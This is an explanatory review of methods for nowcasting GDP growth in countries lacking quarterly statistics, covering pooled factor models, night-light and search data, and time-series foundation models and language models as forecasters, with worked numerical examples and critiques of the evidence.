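Suppose the factors give growth estimates of 5, 4, 2 and 1 percent for the four quarters, an average of 3 percent. The statistics office then publishes annual growth of 4 percent. If the four estimates are equally uncertain, each rises by 1 point, to 6, 5, 3 and 2 percent. If the variance of the fourth quarter's estimate is three times that of each of the others, that estimate receives 2 of the 4 points of total adjustment. The estimates become about 5.7, 4.7, 2.7 and 3 percent, which also average 4.

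The annual figure corrects the year's average but doesn't show when something happened within the year. If a drought hits only that country in the third quarter, the model spreads the loss over the whole year. Until the annual figure comes out, the drought doesn't affect the estimates.

The averaging rule is also only approximate. Suppose an economy produces 20, 20, 20 and 40 over the four quarters of one year, with the harvest in the last quarter. The next year, output in the harvest quarter grows by 10 percent and nothing else changes. Annual output rises 4 percent, from 100 to 104, but the average of the four year-on-year quarterly growth rates is 2.5 percent. In an appendix, Akbal and Giannone describe a version that estimates the weights instead of making them equal.

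The model still needs some data from the country itself, because its coefficients must be estimated from the country's annual record. Data from 1995 to 2024 provide at most 30 growth rates for estimating four or more coefficients. By the formula for short samples, four predictors and 30 observations raise the expected squared error by about 21 percent, even if the factors are known exactly.

### How well does the factor model work?

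Akbal and Giannone tested the model on Kenya and Saudi Arabia, which both switched from annual to quarterly accounts around 2010. They gave the model only the annual figures and compared its quarterly estimates with the published series. They report a strong correlation but no RMSE.

Estimates can correlate strongly with true growth and still have large errors. If true growth is 2, 4, 8 and 10 percent and the model estimates 4, 5, 7 and 8 percent, the correlation is perfect and the annual average is exactly right, but the estimates miss by 2, 1, 1 and 2 points. Part of the match between estimates and true growth also comes from the annual figures, which keep each year's average close to the truth. Estimating the current year is harder because it has no annual figure yet.

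Akbal and Giannone compared their model's growth estimates with the IMF's projections for emerging and developing economies with only annual data. They estimated growth in 2022, 2023 and 2024 as of October of each year and April of the next, then checked both sets of figures against published growth. They conclude that the model achieved "comparable accuracy", even though IMF economists also had trade and financial data and detailed knowledge of each country.

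This evidence is hard to judge because Akbal and Giannone show the results in scatter plots and give no RMSE or other measure of error, even in the appendix. The comparison also has several weaknesses:

- It could include only economies that had already published the year's growth. Few had done so for 2024, so the slowest publishers, which most need a nowcast, count least.
- The IMF's economists worked with the data available at the time, while the model used pseudo-vintages, which include later revisions.
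- The three years came after the worst of the pandemic, and the results may not hold in a sudden crisis.

Even so, matching the IMF's forecasts would be an achievement for a model that uses only GDP figures. Anyone can rerun the model, and it costs much less than a team of economists for each country.

### Large revisions

The model's estimates change much more than the IMF's. For emerging and developing economies from 2018 to 2023, the model's estimate for a given year changed by an average of 3.2 points between October and the following April, compared with 1.2 points for the IMF's projections. The correlation between the October and April figures was 0.61 for the model and 0.94 for the IMF.

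Akbal and Giannone attribute the difference to the model's use of new quarterly data from around the world. They may be right, since forecasters often hesitate to change a published number. But if the revisions reflect only useful information, the April estimates should be much more accurate than the October ones.

For a forecaster who uses information efficiently, the relationship is:

October error variance = April error variance + variance of the revisions

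If revisions follow a normal distribution, the model's average revision of 3.2 points implies a variance of about 16, and the IMF's average of 1.2 points implies a variance of about 2.3. If both forecasts have an RMSE of 4.5 in October (a variance of about 20) and the revisions contain no noise, the model's RMSE should fall to about 2 by April and the IMF's only to 4.2. Akbal and Giannone describe the two as similarly accurate and don't report an advantage of this size in April. Some of the model's revisions are therefore probably noise, although the revision figures cover more countries and years than the accuracy comparison does.

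A finance ministry would find such revisions hard to use. If the estimate of this year's growth falls from 5 percent in October to 2 percent in April, the ministry may already have passed a budget based on the higher figure.

### Where economies move together

The global and regional factors together explain 59 percent of the variation in growth worldwide, but much less in some of the regions where data are scarcest. The last column of the table shows the RMSE relative to that of always forecasting average growth, assuming the factors are known exactly and these shares hold for a typical country.

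| Region | Variation explained by global and regional factors | RMSE relative to forecasting the average |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 92% | 0.28 |
| Europe | 71% | 0.54 |
| Latin America | 61% | 0.62 |
| World | 59% | 0.64 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 43% | 0.75 |
| Asia | 30% | 0.84 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 22% | 0.88 |

Perfect knowledge of the global and regional economy would make growth forecasts for the Middle East and North Africa only 12 percent more accurate than assuming average growth. Adding income-group and activity factors raises this gain to 29 percent there and to 68 percent worldwide, but lowers it to 39 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. The factors' contributions must partly offset one another, so these figures are only a rough guide.

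In Sub-Saharan Africa, movements in the regional factor also fade quickly. Only 17 percent of a movement carries over into the next quarter and about 3 percent into the quarter after that, compared with 91 percent and 83 percent in Europe. Regional data that arrive six months late therefore give little information about the current quarter in Africa.

The links between countries also change. Economies with only annual data sent 61 percent of their exports to the G7 countries in 1990 and only 26 percent in 2024. China's share rose from less than 1 percent to about 21 percent over the same period. The model has a single set of coefficients for 1995 to 2025, so it may overstate the influence of the G7 on these economies today and understate China's.

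### When does pooling help?

The pooled model assumes that countries respond to indicators in the same way, which is never quite true. The question is whether this does more harm than estimating everything from a short national record. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, compared the expected squared errors of the two approaches when there are many countries:

- **National models:** noise variance + h ÷ T
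- **Pooled model:** noise variance + Δ

Pooling data across countries is better when T is smaller than h ÷ Δ, where T is the number of observations per country, h measures the error from estimating the coefficients, and Δ measures how much the countries' true coefficients differ. A longer record reduces the national models' extra error but leaves the pooled model's unchanged.

Suppose each model has a constant and one indicator, and the indicator and the noise both have a variance of 1, so h is about 2. If the indicator's effect varies between countries with a standard deviation of 0.2, Δ is 0.04, and pooling is better when countries have fewer than about 50 observations. Pooling is therefore better with ten years of quarterly data (40 observations) but not with 30 years (120 observations).

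If average growth also varies between countries with a standard deviation of 1 point, Δ rises to 1.04, and pooled data gives less accurate forecasts than almost any national record. The solution is to pool the effects of the indicators but estimate average growth separately for each country. In *Nowcasting from Cross-Sectionally Dependent Panels*, Fosten and Nandi (2021) studied more than 30 advanced and emerging economies and found that a model built this way was more accurate than a forecast based on past growth. Their nowcasts also improved as other countries released their figures. Akbal and colleagues allowed for differences between groups of countries, but not for each country's own average growth.

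Pooling is also risky for unusual cases. Pesaran and colleagues forecast inflation for 187 categories of consumer prices. Of the methods they compared, pooling was the most accurate for 20 percent of the categories and the least accurate for 40 percent. The safest method was empirical Bayes, which combines each category's own estimate with the average across all of them. It beat forecasts estimated separately for each category in 98 percent of cases and was never the least accurate.

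Data from other countries can supply a Bayesian prior for a national estimate. If the average effect of an indicator abroad is 0.5, with a variance of 0.04 between countries, and 20 national observations give an estimate of 0.1 with a variance of 0.05, the combined estimate is 0.32. If 120 national observations gave the same estimate of 0.1, its variance would fall to about 0.008 and the combined estimate to 0.17.

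### Transfer learning

Transfer learning means fitting a model to one set of data and adapting it to another. Lin, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Improving time series estimation and prediction via transfer learning*, used it to forecast 20 economic series for Japan. Predicting every series from the past four quarters of all 20 takes 1,600 coefficients in total, and Japan had only 87 quarters in which every series was available. The researchers used data from nine other countries to estimate the main patterns linking the series, then used Japan's data to estimate how strongly each pattern applied there. Their method also let Japan's estimates depart from the shared patterns, but penalized departures.

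Forecasts for Japan that used patterns shared across countries, without forcing Japan to follow them exactly, had an RMSE 5 percent lower than that of the best model using only Japanese data. A stricter version that forced Japan to follow the shared patterns exactly had an RMSE 2 percent higher than the Japan-only model's. In simulations, strict pooling became less accurate as countries differed more, and eventually did worse than using the short national record with no restrictions.

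Japan does not represent countries with weak statistics well, and the nine other countries are all rich. *Deep Learning Macroeconomics* likewise transfers models from the United States to the euro area and Brazil, which both have plenty of data.

In *A Novel GDP Prediction Technique based on Transfer Learning* (2019), Kumar and Muhuri trained models on the carbon dioxide emissions and GDP per person of one economy, such as the United States or India. They then used the models to estimate missing GDP figures elsewhere, including poorer countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The method still needed about a third of the target country's own data. It also predicts the level of GDP per person, and a 3 percent error in that level is as large as a typical year's growth.

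*Learning Economic Indicators by Aggregating Multi-Level Geospatial Information* (2022) found that a model trained on one Asian country could estimate economic conditions in others without retraining, mainly where culture and geography were similar. But when a country has only annual GDP data, the countries most similar to it often have no quarterly GDP data either.

### Regional totals and national corrections

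Other countries' data may be more useful for estimating a region's total growth than a single country's growth. In *Nowcasting and aggregation* (Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues, 2025), adding up pooled-regression nowcasts for 19 euro-area countries was more accurate than nowcasting the euro area directly. Errors for individual countries partly cancel out in a total. If 20 equally large countries each had an RMSE of 6.6 points and their errors were unrelated, the RMSE for the group would be 1.5 points. A shared error, such as the pooled model's tendency to be 1 point too high, would not cancel out.

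For a single country, Akbal and colleagues suggest a second regression that predicts its published growth from the pooled nowcast and a few national indicators. This could correct the pooled model's regular errors for that country. But a country that publishes only annual growth has just 13 figures for 2010 to 2022. With the pooled nowcast and one national indicator as predictors, estimating the regression from so few figures adds about 32 percent to the expected squared error, according to the short-sample formula, so the correction helps only if it removes more error than that.

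## Can satellite images, web searches and pretrained AI models replace missing statistics?

The pooled IMF model for countries without quarterly GDP relied heavily on web searches and satellite images. Both are available quickly for almost every country, including those whose statistical offices publish little, and governments cannot withhold them. But neither measures GDP, so a forecaster has to convert them into estimates of growth, and the errors in that conversion can be larger than growth itself.

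### Turning night lights into growth

Satellites have recorded the earth's lights at night since 1992. American military weather satellites provide annual figures up to 2013, and a newer sensor, VIIRS, has provided monthly ones since April 2012. Factories, shops and street lamps give off more light as an economy grows, so economists add up the light within a country's borders and calculate how fast it is increasing.

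*Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Beyer, Hu and Yao, 2022) compared light from the newer sensor with official GDP growth in 117 countries from 2013 to 2020. The ranges in the table leave out the highest and lowest tenth of growth rates. The last column shows how much faster light grew when official GDP growth was 1 percentage point higher.

| Country group | Countries | Range of light growth (percent) | Range of GDP growth (percent) | Extra light growth (points) |
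|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 33 | −16 to 24 | −2 to 5 | 0.27 |
| Emerging markets | 61 | −16 to 34 | −3 to 6 | 0.49 |
| Low-income developing countries | 23 | −27 to 41 | −1 to 7 | 0.71 |

The link between growth in satellite-measured light and GDP growth is strongest in low-income countries, and too weak in advanced economies to distinguish from zero. Light growth varies far more than GDP growth in every group of countries.

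The figures in the last column are too low to use for converting light into growth, because random errors in published GDP weaken the estimated relationship. Beyer and colleagues corrected for this by using the number of nights clear enough for the satellite to see the ground, which averages about 27 per quarter. More clear nights mean less noise. They fitted this equation to 84 emerging and developing economies:

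variance of light growth = β × covariance of light growth and published GDP growth + noise per night ÷ number of clear nights

A 1 percent change in true GDP goes with an estimated 1.55 percent change in light (the elasticity β), so a 10 percent fall in light implies a fall in GDP of about 6.5 percent.

The estimate has a standard error of 0.54, so the true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.6. A 10 percent fall in light would mean a 20 percent fall in GDP if the elasticity were 0.5, but a fall of less than 4 percent if it were 2.6.

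### How accurate are night lights?

Beyer and colleagues estimate that 98 percent of the variation in light growth is noise, even after removing each country's average and the movements common to all countries. The noise has a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a forecaster who estimated a quarter's GDP growth by dividing light growth by 1.55 would typically be off by about 10 points. Averaging four quarters would cut the error to about 5 points if the quarterly errors were unrelated, but that is still more than most economies grow in a year.

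A better method gives night-time light very little weight. In the regression Beyer and colleagues used to predict growth, 10 extra points of growth in light raise the prediction by only 0.16 points. By their estimates of signal and noise, adding light lowers the expected error by about 1 percent compared with always predicting the country's average growth, adjusted for movements common to all countries.

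Even so, one of their main results is that the best combination of official growth and light-predicted growth gives the prediction a weight of 67 percent. The weight is high mainly because they estimate official figures to be so unreliable. By their calculation, two-thirds of the variation in published growth in emerging and developing economies is measurement error. The prediction also includes the country's average growth and the common movements, which account for most of its predictive power.

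That calculation probably overstates the errors in GDP, because it treats any change in GDP that doesn't show up in lights as a mistake in the national accounts, though some of those changes may be real. If farming makes up a third of an economy and the harvest falls by 12 percent, GDP falls by 4 percent, but the towns may be as bright as before.

The evidence on farming economies is mixed. Beyer and colleagues found almost the same elasticity in countries with large farm sectors (1.52) as in those with small ones (1.45), though neither estimate is precise. *Developing a Subdistrict-Level Economic Progress Index Using Geospatial Data*, a study of the Indian state of Maharashtra, notes that light correlates poorly with farm output and with poverty in unlit rural areas. Perhaps farm incomes and town activity usually rise together, so light tracks output in ordinary years but not in a drought.

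Light is much better at showing which places are richer than at showing how fast they are growing. The Maharashtra index combines light with population, roads, schools, hospitals and banks, and it explains over 78 percent of the differences in output between districts. Yet it kept rising through the pandemic contraction of 2020–21. Roads and schools remain in place during a recession, so an index partly based on them can rank districts well but miss a slump.

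Some of the noise in night-light data has known causes. Clouds hide tropical countries for much of the year, and summer sunlight hides the lights of places near the poles. In January 2017 engineers recalibrated the sensor, and recorded light rose across the world. A forecaster looking at one country alone could have mistaken this for an economic boom.

In poorly lit countries, a small change in light can be a large percentage change, sometimes more than 200 percent in a year. Beyer and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 5 percent of light growth rates because light and GDP were poorly correlated when they were included. The method therefore works partly by leaving out observations from the countries where forecasters most need help.

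### Google searches

Google publishes an index of how often people search for a topic, as a share of all searches, from 2004 onwards. Google sets the highest value in the chosen period to 100. If searches about Uganda rise from 2 to 3 per million searches and the peak was 4 per million, the index rises from 50 to 75.

Narita and Yin's *In Search of Information* (2018, revised 2019) used web searches for the names of 53 low-income countries from 2004 to 2016. Most of the useful information came from people abroad, such as tourists, traders and investors. Searches for a country's name can rise for good or bad reasons, so the paper separated them into five categories. A 10 percent rise in business searches was associated with GDP about 0.7 percent higher, and the same rise in searches about law and government with GDP about 0.7 percent lower.

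Narita and Yin also compared searches with night lights. In low-income countries, searches were related to GDP after allowing for the previous year's GDP and other variables, while lights were not. In emerging markets, lights were related to GDP and searches were not. This is a stricter test of lights than the one by Beyer and colleagues, because it measures what lights add to information a forecaster already has. But the data were annual and came mostly from the older satellites.

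Narita and Yin's results were much weaker when they tried to predict new data. Adding searches lowered the mean squared error for GDP in 2013 to 2016 by 2.6 percent (about 1.3 percent in RMSE), and the difference was not statistically significant. Even this small gain is probably overstated, because they kept whichever variables did best in the test years, both with and without the search data. Having more variables to choose from can't worsen the result under this method, so some improvement was likely even if searches were useless.

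Search data are least reliable in a crisis, when a finance ministry most wants an early estimate. Narita and Yin found sudden jumps in 178 of 804 annual observations, often after disasters or major policy changes, and their results were generally clearer without those years. Google can also change how it measures searches without notice, and it reports zero when a term gets too few searches. If governments began to rely on the data, somebody could manipulate them with automated searches.

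Later work has concentrated on richer countries. Akbal and colleagues cite a weekly tracker that uses Google searches and a neural network to estimate GDP growth in 46 members of the OECD and the G20, none of which is a low-income country.

### Air pollution and ships

Satellites can also measure nitrogen dioxide, a gas that engines, power stations and factories release when they burn fuel. It lasts only hours in the air, so high readings indicate recent activity nearby. NASA's Aura satellite has measured it since 2004, and Europe's Sentinel-5P has done so in finer detail since 2018.

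Pollution is a poor guide to economic growth that doesn't depend on burning fuel. Ethiopia gets nearly all its electricity from dams, and much of its output comes from small farms. Fires that clear fields also pollute, and clouds block the satellites' view. The relationship between pollution and output also changes over time. If cleaner vehicles cut pollution per unit of output by 3 percent a year, output can grow by 3 percent while pollution stays almost the same.

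Ship tracking uses the radio transponders that larger ships must carry on international voyages. These broadcast the ship's identity, position and draught (how deep it sits in the water). A ship that leaves port deeper than it arrived has probably loaded cargo, and the ship's size gives a rough estimate of the tonnage. The IMF's PortWatch platform has daily estimates starting in 2019, enough for 28 year-on-year quarterly growth rates by the end of 2026, several of them from the pandemic.

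Shipping data could provide some trade information several weeks earlier in countries such as Kenya. Tonnage is a poor measure of value, though, since a shipload of cement is worth far less than one of phones. Landlocked countries' seaborne trade also appears in their neighbours' figures. For example, much of the cargo arriving in Djibouti is on its way to Ethiopia.

Evidence on how well either signal predicts growth in poor countries seems thin. The tests of the pooled IMF model measure its accuracy with all inputs combined, so they can't show how much any one signal contributed.

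### The signals need GDP too

Researchers need GDP data to work out how much growth a given change in satellite-measured light represents. Beyer and colleagues estimated this relationship in countries that publish quarterly GDP. Applying their estimate to Eritrea means assuming that light and output are related there as they are in those countries. Akbal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the errors of quarterly nowcasts in countries without quarterly figures. Annual GDP allows a rough check, but the newer light data cover only about a dozen complete years.

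Errors in official GDP also carry over into the calibrated signal. The quarterly measure that Beyer and colleagues built from lights and official figures has the same average growth as the official series, so if a government overstated growth by 2 points every year, the measure would be 2 points too high as well. It can reveal unusual quarters but not constant exaggeration. Their separate comparison of long-run averages is better suited to detecting constant exaggeration. It suggests that countries with weaker statistics and less public accountability overstate growth by more, though the evidence is only moderately strong.

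These signals are therefore most useful alongside official data, which is how the central bank of the Democratic Republic of the Congo uses them. Kearns reports that economists who do this work warn against substituting new sources for official statistics. Lucrezia Reichlin, who helped develop nowcasting, told him, "First start with the data, then you get to the technique."

### Models trained on other series

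Time-series foundation models are trained on huge collections of unrelated series, such as electricity use, web traffic, shop sales and weather. They can then forecast a new series from its past values without refitting, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares them to language models, which learn from many texts and then continue a new one.

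Amazon's pretrained model Chronos forecasts a series much as a language model predicts the next word. It divides the series by a typical value, so that GDP growth and electricity demand are on similar scales, and sorts the results into numbered bins. It then estimates the probability that the next value will fall into each bin, draws a bin at random using these probabilities, adds it to the series and repeats the process for the following period. Repeating the whole forecast many times gives a range of possible futures, which Chronos converts back to the original units.

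Pretrained models could help countries with short records, because they have already learned common patterns from other data, such as how quickly a series returns to normal after a shock. But a model given only past GDP can't account for a mine that has closed since the last figure.

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) tested three foundation models on 30 general datasets, giving the conventional methods between 2 and 100 percent of each record. They recommend using foundation models zero-shot, without refitting, when a series has fewer than 700 observations and a clear seasonal pattern. In the ten datasets of this kind, conventional methods given less than a fifth of the record either did worse than the zero-shot models or had too little data to fit. Refitting the foundation models on the short series often made them worse, by as much as 52 percent.

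The 700-observation rule may not apply to GDP, even though every country's quarterly record is shorter than that. Year-on-year and annual growth rates have little seasonality, so a foundation model has fewer patterns to recognize in them.

### Tests on macroeconomic data

Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested how well three families of pretrained models forecast New Zealand's growth one quarter ahead, for GDP and three broad sectors, using data from 1999 to 2024. Salesforce's Moirai was by far the best, with an average error of about 0.5 points for GDP, compared with 1.4 for a forecast that repeated the last value. Chronos and TimeGPT were not significantly better than simple methods on GDP.

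Moirai did surprisingly well in the pandemic, with an average error of 2 to 2.5 points from 2020 to 2022, against 6.4 for repeating the last value. Part of the rebound was predictable, because year-on-year growth is bound to be high a year after a collapse, but past GDP contains no information about a coming lockdown. Moirai's training data included economic series, and the New Zealand figures were public long before the test, so the model may have been trained on some of the values it was tested on.

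Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, describe two ways a test can leak later information to a model. The model may have been trained on the values it has to forecast, or on revised figures that nobody had at the time. They built a small model to avoid both. They first trained it on about ten million artificial series and no real data, then adapted it with artificial series that imitate US data as published on each past date. The adaptation takes nine minutes per date.

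Their model beat a simple forecast based on each series' own past in about 80 percent of cases, across many monthly US indicators and forecast horizons. It did at least as well as Chronos-2, a model with 120 times as many parameters. This suggests that foundation models can forecast economic data well even when their training data doesn't include the outcomes, at least in the United States. Carriero and his co-authors also summarize a 2025 comparison on the same US database, which found that combining foundation models with standard economic methods worked better than either alone.

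Only part of this approach would transfer easily to a poor country. Anyone can train on artificial series, but the second step uses an archive of data vintages, which many countries don't have, and about ten years of monthly figures for many indicators.

The Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, released its own model in March 2026. According to *BISTRO* (2026), the bank's economists refitted a general foundation model on its large collection of macroeconomic data. Their main test was the inflation surge of 2021, and the model correctly predicted that high inflation would last. This test provides little evidence of how well the model would forecast GDP in countries with few statistics. Carriero and his co-authors point out that the refitting also used revised data.

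### Language models as forecasters

Language models such as GPT-5 can search the web, read news and official releases, and estimate growth. Testing them on past data is even harder than testing foundation models, because their training data includes many articles that report GDP figures. If a model's true RMSE is 3 points but it has memorized the exact growth figure for half of the test years, its measured RMSE will be only 2.1 points. Instructing the model to ignore later events does not guarantee that it will. A model that has not memorized Sierra Leone's growth rate for 2015 may still draw on reports of the Ebola outbreak there.

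*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by asking for estimates before the figures existed. Four models released in 2025 made hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators, including GDP, for official releases between December 2025 and May 2026. When the models continued after a release, their estimates quickly jumped to the published number, so a test that allows searches after the release date can easily go wrong.

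Zhao and colleagues scored the nowcasts by how well they predicted the stock market's reaction to each release. A score of 0 means a forecast did as well as the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of professional economists, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie. The other three models did worse than the consensus, and one was no better than a simple statistical forecast. The models did well on production and housing and badly on inflation.

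The researchers also simulated hourly bets on the published figures. Three of the four models earned more on GDP than bets based on the Atlanta Federal Reserve's nowcast, but bets based on the New York Federal Reserve's nowcast earned even more. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the bets were not independent. In one period, all 1,423 of GPT-5's bets on GDP depended on the same published figure.

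In July and August 2026, they tested a different design using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored −0.080 alone and 0.020 when one copy coordinated the work, another did the research and a third checked it. Together, the three copies stayed closer to the consensus and got the direction right more often. Smaller departures from a safe forecast did less harm when they were wrong, as with shrinkage in small samples.

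### What about poorer countries?

No published study from 2026 seems to have tested either kind of model on GDP growth in a low-income country. Zhao and colleagues leave other countries to future work and suggest the euro area as the next step. Their scoring method would be difficult to use in most poor countries, which lack both regular surveys of professional forecasters and stock markets that react within minutes to a GDP release. Good results for the United States may also not hold in these countries, because a language model searching for news about the American economy finds far more than it would for Eritrea.

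The closest work on Africa, *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026), used a model trained on satellite images to estimate changes in household wealth between 2015 and 2025. It compared them with GDP per person in several African countries. Estimated wealth tended to rise in countries such as Kenya and Senegal, where GDP per person grew, and to fall in countries such as Nigeria and South Africa, where it declined. But matching a ten-year trend is much easier than estimating growth in a single year, and wealth changes more slowly than output.

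Testing nowcasts live in poor countries would be slow but possible. Researchers might wait two years for an official figure from the slowest publishers, such as Cambodia. Testing in ten low-income countries with quarterly accounts at once would provide 40 results a year, though a global shock would affect many of the countries at the same time. Researchers would have to record each nowcast before the official figure came out, then score it alongside a simple forecast of average growth.

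AI may also help by improving official data. Kearns reports that Madagascar's customs service recently began using AI agents to check import declarations against invoices and ship manifests and flag inconsistencies. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on trade statistics, but more accurate import records would give forecasters a better version of an indicator that already has a long history.
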